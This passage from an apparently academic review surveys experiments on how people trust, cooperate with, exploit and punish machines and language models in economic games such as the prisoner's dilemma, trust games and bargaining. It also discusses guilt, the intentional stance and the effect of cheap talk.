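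These are correlations, and participants' general opinion of ChatGPT could affect both their ratings and their willingness to switch. Taking advice also differs from cooperating, because an adviser gains nothing by naming the wrong country and the participant only has to worry about whether it knows the answer. In a prisoner's dilemma, a partner can gain at the participant's expense, and a clever partner may be better at doing so.

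In 2024, researchers had 730 people play a dictator game and a one-shot trust game with robots, shown in pictures that ranged from very mechanical to almost human. In this trust game, the participant decides how much money to send, the experimenters triple it, and the robot decides how much to send back, so the participant risks losing money. In the dictator game, people gave more to the robots that looked more capable of feeling, and in the trust game they sent more to the robots that looked more capable of planning and acting.

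Because pictures can differ in other ways, such as attractiveness, the researchers ran another experiment with 150 people in which they kept the picture the same and changed only a written description. People were more generous in the dictator game if they read that the robot could feel pain, whether or not it could plan. They sent more in the trust game if they read that it could plan its actions and control itself, whether or not it could feel. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation between ratings and behaviour, although the partners were robots, not language models.

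The result for generosity makes sense, because there is little point in being nice to something that can't feel anything. The result for trust is less obvious, because a robot needs as much agency to decide to keep the money as it does to return it. The participants seem to have assumed that a capable robot would also be fair.

Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, varied the other player's warmth and skill separately. Their 400 American participants each had ten tokens, worth a penny each, and played the same kind of trust game once. They read that the other player was either a human or an AI agent, and that its skill in the game was one or ten out of ten. To vary warmth, the researchers called the player a "partner" who "wants what's best for you" or an "opponent" who "wants what's best for them". The table shows the average number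 of tokens participants sent.

| | Wants what's best for the participant | Wants what's best for itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Human** | 6.31 | 4.85 |
| **AI agent** | 6.32 | 3.47 |

The machine penalty disappeared when the AI agent's goal was to do what was best for the participant. When its goal was to benefit itself, people sent it 1.38 fewer tokens than they sent an equally selfish human. Skill mattered much less than intentions, and about equally for humans and AI agents. Highly skilled players received 5.56 tokens and unskilled ones 4.89. Samson and Zaleskiewicz had expected skill to matter more than warmth for machines, but warmth mattered more.

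The researchers relate the result to the fear of an AI that pursues its own goals. A more ordinary explanation is that people may assume even a selfish human will feel some pressure to give a little back, but not assume this of a selfish machine. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. The difference in how much warmth mattered for humans and machines was also only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers changed "partner" to "opponent" when they changed the stated intention.

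Still, this experiment comes closest to changing only the attributed intention, and warmth had a large effect on trust. But participants moved first, before the other player had done anything kind or unkind to them, so they had no favour to return. If they sent more tokens to an AI agent with the stated intention of doing what was best for them, it was probably because they expected more back. The study therefore doesn't show that people reward a machine for its good intentions, which Rabin's model would require. To show that, a study would need participants to react to something the machine had already done.

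### Anger at a clever opponent

In *When Trust Collides*, 30 participants each played three long games against opponents labelled as human, rule-based AI or language model. GPT-4 Turbo chose the opponent's moves under every label, with instructions to maximise its own score. When asked afterwards which of the two AI opponents they morally condemned more for betraying them, 25 of the 30 participants chose the language model.

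Their interview comments are consistent with this. One participant said of betrayal by the rule-based AI, "I don't feel anything; it's just the fixed choices of code." Another complained that the language model had betrayed them in the last round, saying, "It is very clever, but I am very angry." This participant had considered defecting in that round too, but decided against it. A third found the language model funny, was a little angry with it, and would have preferred it "to be less clever".

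One explanation in the study for why people condemned the language model more is that it writes so naturally that its betrayals seem deliberate. But the model wrote nothing to the players during the game. The rules forbade communication, and players showed their moves with cards marked "Cooperation" and "Defection". If the model's language made its betrayals seem deliberate, the players must have been remembering language from elsewhere, and 23 of the 30 used such models almost every day.

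Participants talked about the supposed human in terms of shared interests. One said that the other player also wanted to win money and should be just as ready to cooperate. Another wanted to test the opponent's character before choosing a strategy. The first participant dismissed the rule-based AI because it "cannot actually obtain money". The same is true of a language model, but nobody seems to have said so.

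*When Trust Collides* includes no quotes from participants about being betrayed by the supposed human, and its question about moral condemnation offered only the two AIs as answers. We therefore don't know whether the language model made people angrier than a human would have. The researchers also scored how readily people resumed cooperation after a breakdown, based on the number of friendly moves the opponent made before cooperation resumed. The score was higher with the supposed human than with the supposed language model. The researchers interpret this as greater tolerance of humans, but it could also mean that people required more friendly moves from the human before cooperating again.

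The sample is also small and unusual, with 30 participants who were all between 18 and 29 and had all used language models before. People who rarely use chatbots might see the language model as just another computer program, and older people might react in yet another way. Even so, the contrast between the two AI opponents is hard to explain by how they played, since both were the same model with the same instructions. The label alone seems to have led participants to see a loss as something like a betrayal rather than as impersonal.

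### What people mean by "has intentions"

A participant who agrees that a chatbot has intentions may sincerely believe it. She may instead be speaking loosely, as people do when they say a car doesn't want to start. Or she may have found that treating the chatbot as if it had intentions helps her predict what it will do.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. To predict a chess computer, for example, we could study its circuits (the physical stance) or work out what its designers built it to do (the design stance). It is usually easier to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and then ask what a player like that would do next. Dennett thought the stance works because it picks out real patterns in behaviour, and that a system we can reliably predict in this way has beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense. If he is right,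 treating a system as if it had beliefs because this predicts it well is close to correctly believing that it has them.

With human partners we rarely have to choose between these readings, but with chatbots they lead to different behaviour. Someone who uses the stance only to predict should not be upset when the prediction fails, but someone who believes that the chatbot meant to cheat her may pay to punish it. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) makes a related distinction between "ironic" attributions, like the feelings we ascribe to a character in a novel, and "unironic" ones, which we would stand by if asked whether we meant them. He adds that the distinction is often blurred, and that some users may not know which kind they are making. Detachment is harder with companion chatbots, because their designers make them use emotional language and speak in the first person.

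Some evidence suggests that people who attribute intentions to machines often don't mean it literally. People in von Schenk and colleagues' survey were much more willing to say that machines act as if they want money than that they want it. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that users regularly attribute beliefs, intentions and goals to artificial systems while acknowledging that the systems have none. The anger of participants in *When Trust Collides* is harder to reconcile with this, although people also get angry at objects they don't think have minds.

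Direct questions may be the wrong way to measure whether people see a mind in a language model. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) notes that people's explicit statements about a robot's mind often disagree with indirect measures, such as how they predict its behaviour. Blount's comparison would give a clearer answer. If people paid more to punish a language model for defecting than to punish a random device for the same defection, they would be treating the model's defection as intentional, regardless of their answers on a questionnaire.

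The intentional stance can be useful even to someone who doubts that the chatbot has a mind. *Predicting the Machine* starts from the idea that cooperation with AI may fail because people find its behaviour hard to predict. It reports that presenting the AI in terms of intentions narrows the gap, which fits Dennett's account well. But the stance can also mislead people if they attribute the wrong intentions, as many of He and colleagues' participants may have done when they expected GPT-4o to cooperate about as often as a human.

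Whether people are mistaken to see intentions in a language model depends partly on what the model is like. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether models represent the world internally and whether they act in stable ways that beliefs and goals would explain. They think the evidence for internal representations is strong. One of their examples is a small language model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The researchers could tell from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

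However, a model can keep track of a board without wanting to win. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for goals and intentions suggestive but inconclusive. Models adjust to other players in games, and coding agents make plans and revise them when something fails, which supports the idea that they have goals. They think the most serious objection is that a small change in the prompt can make a model behave very differently. If renaming the two moves in a prisoner's dilemma can make a cooperative model erratic, it is hard to say what the model was trying to achieve.

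Goldstein and Levinstein offer two possible replies. The model may have a stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, that leads to different behaviour in different situations. Or each conversation may create a separate agent with its own goals. In that case, a participant could be right that her partner intends to cooperate with her for the next ten rounds, but wrong to expect the same intention from the same chatbot in a new conversation tomorrow.

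*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues more confidently that language agents (systems built around a language model that can plan and act) can have beliefs and desires on a wide range of philosophical accounts. It makes an exception for the view that a mind must work internally much as a human mind does.

Critics reply that a language model only predicts the next word, so there is nothing left for intentions to explain. Shevlin disagrees, because a complete description of the brain's cells wouldn't show that people have no intentions either. He takes more seriously the objection that a chatbot's statements about what it wants are poor evidence. Models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of people describing their feelings and plans, so we would expect a chatbot to say "I want to help you" whether or not it wanted anything.

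Shevlin also thinks that language models are better candidates for having some mental states than others. We attribute beliefs, desires and intentions largely from what someone does over time, so a system very unlike us might have them. Emotions and bodily sensations seem to depend much more on how human bodies and brains work. On this view, a participant could well be right that a chatbot aims to win, but would probably be wrong to think it feels guilty about winning.

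The angry participant in *When Trust Collides* is a good example. GPT-4 Turbo had instructions to maximise its own score, and defecting in the last round did that. Someone who takes Dennett's view could say the participant was right to see a purpose behind the move. But the researchers had written that purpose into the prompt, and the participant was angry with the model.

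## Why people cooperate less with a machine they expect to cooperate

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, being sure that a partner will cooperate is no reason to cooperate. The payoffs in Anwar and Georgalos's game show why. Suppose a participant thinks that the chatbot will cooperate with probability p. If she cooperates, she expects 30p points, because she gets 30 when it cooperates and nothing when it defects. If she defects, she expects 37p + 17(1 − p), or 17 + 20p. By defecting she therefore gains

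17 − 10p.

A player who defects instead of cooperating gains 17 points if she is certain that the chatbot will defect and 7 if she is certain that it will cooperate. The more confident she is that it will cooperate, the less she gains by defecting, but defecting is always the better choice if she cares only about points.

Many people cooperate anyway, so they must care about something else. Suppose that the participant would feel bad about betraying a cooperative partner, and would give up g points to avoid the feeling. She has the feeling only if she defects and the partner cooperates, so it reduces her expected gain from defecting by gp. She now does better to cooperate if

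p > 17 / (10 + g).

If g is 15, she cooperates when she thinks the partner has more than a 68% chance of cooperating. If g is 5, the formula gives a threshold of 1.13, which is higher than any probability, so she defects however sure she is of the partner. The cutoff is a g of 7, the amount she gains by defecting against someone who is certain to cooperate.

Now suppose that her g is 15 for a person and 5 for a chatbot, and that she thinks each is 80% likely to cooperate. She will cooperate with the person and defect against the chatbot. Anyone who saw only her choices might conclude that she trusted the person more, although she trusted both equally. Here g stands for guilt, but a wish to return a kindness or a concern for the partner's earnings would have much the same effect.

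### Repeated games

When the same two players meet again, a participant who gains points by defecting can lose them in later rounds. The table shows her expected points in a game that lasts five rounds on average if she always defects or if she plays grim trigger, which means cooperating until her partner defects and then always defecting.

| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects | Partner always cooperates |
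|---|---|---|---|
| **Participant plays grim trigger** | 150 | 68 | 150 |
| **Participant always defects** | 105 | 85 | 185 |

Grim trigger earns 45 points more than always defecting when the partner also plays grim trigger, and 17 points fewer when the partner always defects. If those are the only two possibilities, grim trigger is the better choice when the chance that the partner plays it is above 17/62, or about 27%. The participant can therefore be fairly pessimistic about her partner and still have a selfish reason to start by cooperating.

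Against a partner who always cooperates, grim trigger earns 35 points fewer than always defecting. Suppose the participant is sure that the chatbot will open with cooperation, but doesn't know whether it would punish a defection. Grim trigger is then worth choosing only if she sees at least a 35/80 chance, or about 44%, that it would. That threshold is up from 27% because she has ruled out a partner who always defects. A chatbot known never to punish defection may therefore get less cooperation than one known to punish it.

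### Equal expectations and different choices

Karpus and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments to test whether people cooperate less with machines because they distrust them or because they are more willing to exploit them. The machines were simple programs, not language models. The table shows the share of participants who expected their partner to cooperate in four standard games, and the share who cooperated themselves.

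| | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected the machine to cooperate | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust game, first player** | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| **Trust game, second player** | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| **Chicken** | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| **Stag hunt** | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

People's expectations of cooperation from the machine and from a human did not differ significantly in any of the games. But people cooperated significantly less with the machine when they played second in the trust game, and in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. In all three cases, a player who expects cooperation earns more by defecting. The first player in the trust game earns more by cooperating if the partner will too, and people in that role cooperated with the machine about as often as with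 a human.

The second player's choice is the clearest evidence, because the second player doesn't have to predict what the other will do. Three quarters of participants shared the money with a human who had trusted them, but only a third shared it with a machine that had made the same move.

In the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated less with the machine than with a human, and almost all of the difference came from those who expected their partner to cooperate. Of the 59 participants who expected cooperation from a human, 42 cooperated (71%), compared with 28 of the 52 who expected it from the machine (54%). Those who expected defection cooperated at about the same rate with a human (7 of 41) as with the machine (8 of 49). If as many people had expected cooperation from the machine as from a human, but otherwise behaved the same, 38% would have cooperated with it instead of 36%.

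Results from the game of Chicken also count against distrust as the explanation. People cooperated less with machines in both Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma. Distrust could explain this in the prisoner's dilemma, but in Chicken it should have made them cooperate more. In Chicken, two cooperators get 70 points each and two defectors get nothing, while a lone defector gets 100 and a lone cooperator 20. Someone who expects her partner to defect should therefore cooperate, because 20 points are better than none.

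The evidence from these two games is weaker than it may look. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, and both gaps would just miss the usual 5% threshold with two-sided tests. With about 100 people per group, the prisoner's dilemma difference of seven percentage points in expectations could also be real without reaching significance. The result for the second player in the trust game is large enough that neither limitation affects it.

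### Guilt

The first player in the trust game may cooperate only because she hopes to earn more, so a second player who takes the money might feel that he hasn't betrayed a kindness. Karpus and colleagues therefore invented a game with three steps. The participant can end the game or pass the turn to her partner. The partner can end it or pass the turn back, but passing it back can't earn the partner more than ending the game would, and may earn nothing. If the partner passes it back, the participant either keeps two dollars for herself or splits them evenly with the partner.

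Most participants passed the first turn, 86% with a human partner and 91% with a machine. Passing made sense only if they expected kindness in return. Once the partner passed the turn back, 43% shared the money with the human and 22% with the machine. Participants who kept everything reported significantly less guilt when the partner was a machine.

People gave these ratings after choosing, so the ratings can't prove that people shared with humans to avoid guilt. They may also understate the difference, because the people who would have felt worst about betraying a human presumably shared the money and had no betrayal to feel guilty about.

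Among other explanations for the gap, the researchers considered the possibility that people simply want to beat machines. In the stag hunt, two cooperators get 100 points each, and a player who defects gets 50 whatever the partner does. Someone who defects against a cooperator therefore finishes 50 points ahead of her partner but earns 50 fewer than she would by cooperating. If people mainly wanted to beat the machine, many should have defected despite this loss, but 91% of those who expected the machine to cooperate also cooperated. With human partners the figure was 98%, and Karpus and colleagues attribute the difference to people being less confident in their predictions about the machine.

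The lower cooperation is also not explained by people treating machines as outsiders. People cooperate less with members of other groups because they expect less cooperation from them, but here they did not expect less from machines. The researchers also found no sign that people deliberate more with a machine and follow their intuition more with a human. People do, however, think AI relies more on reason than humans do. PublicPolicy.ie's *Does Interacting with AI Make Us Think More Rationally?* summarises a 2026 study in which participants rated the decision-making of AI at 8.35 and that of a typical human at 4.33, on a scale from feeling to reason that went up to 9.

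This difference fits an explanation that Karpus and colleagues suggest but did not test. When a human cooperates, people may think she weighed her own interests against her partner's and gave something up. When a machine cooperates, they may think it is carrying out whatever objective its developers gave it, so they don't see a sacrifice and feel no need to make one in return. If that is right, people exploit machines because they don't credit them with good intentions, even though they expect them to behave as humans would. The participants' own explanations give this some support. Those who cooperated with a machine were more likely to say they did it for their own benefit, while those who cooperated with a human were more likely to mention mutual benefit.

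### Distrust and exploitation in later studies

*Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from Jaume I University in Spain, also compared choices with beliefs. The artificial partner in its laboratory experiment was a program that acted like a human player and on behalf of one. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, participants were as likely to cooperate with the program as with another person. When the game lasted a fixed number of rounds, they cooperated less with the program. They were also more likely to exploit the program than to exploit a human.

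The one-shot result contradicts the American one from 2021. The experiments had different participants, and in the Spanish one a person stood to benefit from the program's earnings, so either difference could explain the contradiction. But the result on exploitation agrees with what Karpus and colleagues found, even with a human beneficiary.

A British experiment also found that people cooperated almost as much with AI as with humans overall, but their motives clearly differed. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2025), 402 people played one-shot prisoner's dilemmas with partners labelled as a human or an AI bot, and as female, male, non-binary or without a gender. The bots were not language models that participants could talk to. In each game, participants chose a move and said what they expected their partner to do. They cooperated with 50.7%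 of the humans and 47.8% of the bots, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Participants expected their partner to cooperate in 30% of the cases where they defected against a human and in 41% of the cases where they defected against a bot. The table converts these figures into shares of all decisions.

| | Human partner | AI bot |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperated** | 51% | 48% |
| **Defected, expecting cooperation (exploitation)** | 15% | 21% |
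| **Defected, expecting defection (distrust)** | 35% | 31% |

Exploitation was nearly seven points more common with bots, and distrust was about four points less common. These differences largely cancel out, so cooperation was only three points lower with bots. An experiment that recorded only choices, and not expectations, would have shown that small gap but missed the two larger differences behind it.

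People's motives for defecting varied even more with their partner's gender label. Of the people who defected against partners labelled female, 49% expected them to cooperate, compared with 18% of those who defected against partners labelled male. Most people who defected against males did so because they expected them to defect. The pattern was similar for humans and bots, so a label alone can affect both what people expect from a machine and how willing they are to take advantage of it. Female bots were the only bots to receive significantly less cooperation than humans with the same label (55% against 62%).

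These figures depend on people reporting their predictions honestly. Someone who wants to defect may say she expects her partner to defect because it makes her look less selfish. If people feel more need for this excuse when the partner is human, they will say they distrust humans more and appear to exploit them less, even if they expect the same from humans and machines. Karpus and colleagues found that it made no difference whether people predicted or chose first, which is some evidence against this explanation. The second player in the trust game also can't use this excuse, because she already knows that the first player cooperated.

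### Whether anybody gets the money

The simplest reason not to feel guilty about exploiting a machine is that it can't spend money. von Schenk and colleagues tested how much this matters with 1,198 Americans, of whom 899 made decisions. Each participant played either a dictator game or a reciprocity game, in which the partner first made a kind or unkind move. They chose 30 times between two splits of the money, one of which was better for them. Their partner was either a human or a program that imitated one, and participants paired with the program were told different things about its earnings.

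| Who received the partner's money | How often participants chose the less selfish split |
|---|---|
| **A human partner** | 30% |
| **An uninvolved person, through the machine** | 24% |
| **The programmer, through the machine** | 24% |
| **The machine itself** | 13% |
| **Nobody** | 9% |
| **Participants received no information** | 14% |

People were less generous to machines than to human partners, but most of this gap disappeared when a person received the machine's money. A small gap remained, even though the money went to a human in both cases.

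The researchers also estimated how much weight people put on the partner's earnings. When participants were ahead of a human partner, they put a weight of 0.35 on the partner's money and 0.65 on their own, so they would pay about 53 pence to give the partner another pound. The weight on the partner's money was about 0.24 when the partner was a machine with a human beneficiary, and close to zero when the machine had no beneficiary.

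These weights give a rough estimate of g. In the prisoner's dilemma above, someone who betrays a cooperator gets 37 points and leaves the partner with none. If she puts a weight of 0.65 on her own points, the 37 are worth about 24 to her, so g is about 13. She would cooperate if she thought a human partner had at least a 74% chance of cooperating. For a machine with a human beneficiary, g falls to about 9 and she would need a chance of at least 90%. For a machine without one, g is zero and she always defects. The exact numbers are tentative, because the weights come from a different kind of decision and the calculation leaves out reciprocity. But they show how someone can expect the same cooperation from a human and a machine and still treat them differently.

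People disliked being behind a machine partner as much as being behind a human one, even if nobody received the machine's money. Apparently people can envy a machine without feeling guilty towards it.

The results on reciprocity don't settle whether people need to see good intentions in a machine before they return its kindness. Participants rewarded kind moves by humans. They rewarded kind moves by machines about as much if a person received the machine's money, and not at all if nobody did. The person who received the money had neither written the program nor made the kind move, so participants were probably not thanking that person for good intentions. They may have treated the program's move as a favour, or the move may simply have reminded them to be kind. When nobody received the money, the lack of reciprocity doesn't show that participants saw no intention. They may have recognised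 a favour but had no way to return it, since extra money would have done the machine no good.

Von Schenk and colleagues reviewed 160 earlier studies and found that the instructions in 132 of them didn't specify what happened to the machine's earnings, so participants didn't know whether any person benefited. In their own experiment, participants who weren't told behaved much like those who read that the machine kept the money. The machine penalty in a typical study may therefore partly reflect participants' guess that no person loses out when the machine earns less.

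That guess seems self-serving. After the game, 42% of the uninformed participants said that the machine's money went to no one. The researchers then gave the same instructions to 150 people who did not play and had nothing to gain. Only 18% of this group thought the money went to no one, while 21% thought the experimenter kept it, compared with 4% of the players. Different assistants classified the two groups' written answers, which may have affected the figures, but the difference is large. Exploiting a machine may lead some people to believe that doing so is harmless.

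People sometimes exploit a machine even when its earnings go to someone else. In a further version of their trust game, Karpus and colleagues told participants that the machine earned money for an institution, and participants still exploited it. People may feel less sympathy for an institution than for a person, but participants in the Spanish experiment also exploited a program that acted for a human. Whether somebody loses money explains a good part of the gap in generosity, but it can't fully explain why people exploit machines.

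### Whether the machine can retaliate

People may also cooperate with one another because they worry about how a disappointed partner will respond. In a one-shot game neither a human nor a machine can respond, so this worry can't directly explain the results from 2021. It could still affect them indirectly if people bring everyday habits into the laboratory. Karpus and colleagues point out that a driver who pushes in may get an angry look from another driver, but not from a self-driving car.

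In a repeated game, the partner can respond. In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) had 1,847 people play ten repeated prisoner's dilemmas online. Their partners were humans, a program that imitated earlier human players, or a program that had learned to maximise its own earnings. Neither program was a language model. Participants knew which kind of partner they faced.

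The researchers varied the chance of another round around a critical value of 58%. In their game, two cooperators got 90 points each and two defectors 40, while a lone defector got 120 and a lone cooperator nothing. A player therefore gains 30 points by defecting against a cooperator and 40 by defecting against a defector. The critical value is the sum of these gains divided by 120, the difference between the best and worst payoffs. At this value, grim trigger and always defecting earn the same against a partner who is equally likely to play either. Above it, the theory predicts a jump in cooperation. The table shows how often people cooperated in the first round of a game, leaving out the first three games as practice.

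| Partner | 40% chance of another round | 55% | 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human** | 41% | 53% | 77% |
| **Program that imitated humans** | 26% | 30% | 65% |
| **Program that maximised its earnings** | 10% | 8% | 57% |

The imitating program cooperated about as often as people did, so its behaviour can't easily explain why it received 12 to 23 percentage points less cooperation. The gaps between the three kinds of partner grew as participants played more games.

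The program that maximised its earnings never cooperated in the first round when the chance of another round was 40% or 55%, and people soon stopped cooperating with it. When the chance was 85%, it opened every game with cooperation. People could see this from one game to the next, yet only 57% opened with cooperation themselves. They averaged 87 points a round to the program's 56, so they must have defected against its cooperation more often than it defected against theirs. They gained little by this, since both sides would have earned 90 by cooperating throughout.

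This looks like exploitation, but participants may have distrusted a program they knew aimed to maximise its earnings, just as people seemed to distrust the self-interested AI agent in Samson and Zaleskiewicz's trust game. Blonski and colleagues paid participants for accurate answers about their partners' strategies after the games, but their main results rest on choices, which can't distinguish exploitation from distrust.

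Just knowing that a partner is a machine can also reduce cooperation. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which a bot played cooperatively in a repeated game. People cooperated with it less when they knew it was a bot. The possibility of retaliation was the same either way, although they may have taken it less seriously from a machine.

### The average gap

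*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 146 studies published between 2003 and 2024 that compared human partners with machines, including chatbots, virtual humans and robots, that performed equally well. Most of that period came before ChatGPT, so the averages are weak evidence about language models.

The researchers grouped the results by type of behaviour or judgement instead of calculating a single figure for cooperation. They expressed each difference in standard deviations, which measure how much people vary. A negative number means less of that behaviour or judgement with a machine than with a human.

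| | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing in a dictator game** | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| **Moral engagement, including guilt** | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 |
| **Strategic choices in economic games** | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 |
| **Trust shown in behaviour** | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |

The difference in strategic choices was small (0.09 standard deviations) and not statistically significant. In a game where about half of people cooperate, that is about four percentage points, compared with the 13 that Karpus and colleagues found in the prisoner's dilemma. Even the lower end of the interval corresponds to only nine points.

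Exploitation would produce this pattern. People rely on machines about as much as on humans when they need something from them, but share less and feel less guilty when they have the upper hand. The average for strategic choices is harder to interpret because it mixes games in which selfish players would make different moves. If people cooperate less with machines only when defecting earns them more, as in the 2021 experiments, the difference would shrink in such an average. The findings on prosocial behaviour and moral engagement were consistent, but come from only nine and eight studies, respectively.

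*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* describes the machine penalty as a recurring finding, but concludes that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation.

### Language models as partners

*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) used a language model as the partner, unlike the experiments described so far in this section, and also varied whether a person could benefit from the model's earnings. At the University of Osaka, 78 participants bargained over 100 points for ten rounds, either with one another or with GPT-5.4. One player proposed a split, and if the other rejected it, they swapped roles, with at most three proposals. Each rejection reduced the value of any later agreement to 60% of what it had been for the player who proposed first and to 40% for the other.

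In one version with GPT-5.4, the model's points were worth nothing to anyone. In another, the model's earnings could go to a different participant, because each participant had a 50% chance of being paid what the model had earned in the same role against someone else.

| | Human partner | GPT-5.4, no beneficiary | GPT-5.4, human beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average opening offer by participants** | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
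| **Opening offers of an equal split (out of 130)** | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| **Unfair opening offers that participants accepted** | 85% | 86% | 98% |

Participants offered the model less than they offered a human, and their average offer to the model was no higher when a person could benefit. But they were more likely to accept an offer below 50 points from the model if a person could benefit. Fu and colleagues suggest that proposers were in such a strong position that they saw little need to be generous. Someone who rejects an offer, however, directly takes money away from whoever would have received it.

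Some participants might instead have accepted poor offers because they misunderstood the payment rules and hoped to receive the model's share themselves. To avoid hinting at the desired behaviour, the researchers said only that a participant's own payment might depend on the AI's earnings, without spelling out that points for the model could go to another participant. The study is also small, with 26 people in each version, and the basic statistical test treats repeated decisions by the same person as independent.

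People also gave up money to reject the model's offers when nobody benefited from its earnings. GPT-5.4 nearly always offered 40 points. Participants rejected 18 of its opening offers, and in every case their counteroffer would have left them with less than they had refused. On average they offered the model 19 points and asked for 81, which were worth 32 after the delay. With human partners, 11 of 15 rejections led to a counteroffer of this kind. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with the finding that people dislike earning less than a machine as much as earning less than a person. Without a random device for comparison, it is impossible to tell whether these participants were punishing GPT-5.4 for a stingy offer or disliked the unequal split itself.

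The closest evidence on the prisoner's dilemma comes from 54 participants who played against GPT-5.2 but could not talk to it. Anwar and Georgalos found that the model opened with cooperation in at least 98% of games, while the participants did so in 50 to 65%. They estimate that 40% of participants followed a strategy of always defecting. That strategy lost them money because the model retaliated. Against grim trigger or tit-for-tat, always defecting earns a participant £3.60 less than cooperating over an average game.

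Without comparable human pairs or predictions from the participants, we can't say whether people would have treated one another better, or why so many defected. Some of the persistent defectors may have expected GPT-5.2 to defect, and others may have hoped that it would keep cooperating whatever they did. Both groups would have been wrong, and some participants seem to have noticed, since the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three.

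## What conversation and promises change

Anwar and Georgalos found that participants who played with GPT-5.2 without conversation cooperated in 49% of rounds, while those who chatted with it once before each game cooperated in 84%. Economists call this kind of conversation cheap talk, because messages are free to send and neither side has to do what it said.

### How cheap talk can change a decision

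People cooperate much more when they can talk, as the psychologist Daniel Balliet found in a 2010 review of earlier experiments. In theory, non-binding talk shouldn't help in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A selfish player earns more if her partner cooperates, whatever she plans to do herself, so she will promise to cooperate even if she intends to defect. A partner who knows this learns nothing from the promise.

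One reason is that many people are more honest than the theory assumes, so what they say they will do is some guide to what they do. With a chatbot, a participant has to judge whether its messages predict its moves, and she can believe they do without believing that the chatbot means what it says.

Talk also lets two players agree on a plan, even if neither has goodwill toward the other. In a repeated game, a player who doesn't know whether her partner will play grim trigger or always defect can't tell whether she would gain by cooperating, and one message can resolve that uncertainty. If the chatbot writes that it will choose A until she chooses B, she also learns that it will retaliate, which she would otherwise discover only by defecting.

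Finally, a participant who has said "I'll choose A" breaks a promise if she defects. In the one-shot version of Anwar and Georgalos's game, someone who would give up only five points to avoid betraying a chatbot defects however sure she is that the chatbot will cooperate. If she would give up another five points to keep her word, she cooperates once she thinks the chatbot is at least 80% likely to cooperate. Her willingness to give up the extra five points needn't depend on the chatbot having feelings, because she may simply dislike lying.

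### Talking machines before ChatGPT

Programs could send people non-binding messages before language models existed. In 2018, *Cooperating with machines* reported an experiment in which 66 volunteers played three games, including the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, with one another and with S#, a learning program that could send pre-written messages. Without messages, neither the human pairs nor the human-program pairs cooperated often. Allowing messages doubled the share of rounds in which both players cooperated, for both kinds of pair. But many participants couldn't tell S# from a person, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to promises from a partner they know is a machine.

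*When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2022) describes an experiment in Hong Kong in which participants played six rounds with a partner that was either human or AI, and either cooperative or uncooperative. When the partner proposed cooperation and kept its word, about 60% to 80% of participants proposed cooperation, committed to it and then cooperated, whether the partner was a human or an AI. Participants were more likely to commit to cooperation and to cooperate with the cooperative AI than with the uncooperative one. The paper appeared three months before ChatGPT, so its participants had much less experience of talking to machines than people have now.

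### One conversation with GPT-5.2

Anwar and Georgalos varied when participants could chat with the model. Some could chat for three minutes before the first round of each game, but not again during that game. Others could chat for two minutes before every round. The researchers also had pairs of humans chat before every round. The table shows how often the human participants cooperated.

| Partner and conversation | All rounds | Last three games |
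|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2, none** | 49% | 55% |
| **GPT-5.2, once per game** | 84% | 84% |
| **GPT-5.2, before every round** | 85% | 83% |
| **Human, before every round** | 76% | 80% |

Joint cooperation, which counts only the rounds in which both sides cooperated, was a little lower. With GPT-5.2 it was 45% without conversation, 81% with one conversation and 83% with conversation before every round. If a participant starts cooperating again while the model is still punishing her, the round counts towards her own cooperation but not towards joint cooperation. Joint cooperation is the better measure of how well a pair did, but a participant's own choices show how she treated the model.

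Talking before every round raised cooperation by less than one percentage point compared with talking only once. Between humans, the difference was 11 points in a 2024 experiment by the economists Fabian Dvorak and Sebastian Fehrler. Anwar and Georgalos, who copied that experiment's payoffs, suggest that people use later conversations to repair cooperation after a defection, and that there was little to repair with GPT-5.2 because it opened nearly every game by cooperating.

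Random errors may be another reason. In Dvorak and Fehrler's game, each move had a 10% chance of registering as its opposite, so a player who had cooperated sometimes appeared to have defected. It is more useful for players to keep talking when they have such errors to explain.

When they conversed before every round, participants cooperated with GPT-5.2 eight percentage points more often than with a human. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051) and shrank to three points in the last three games. These results show no sign of a machine penalty, although the margin of error in the last three games is wide enough to include one of about seven points. Anwar and Georgalos had no human pairs play without conversation, so we don't know whether conversation removed a penalty or there was none to begin with.

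The treatments also took place in different laboratories and allowed different amounts of time for talking, so the conversation may not account for all of the rise from 49% to 84%. But a 35-point difference between students at two British universities would be surprising, and gains of this size aren't unusual between humans. Andres found in 2023 that a conversation before the game raised cooperation by 48 or 57 points, depending on how much a lone cooperator lost.

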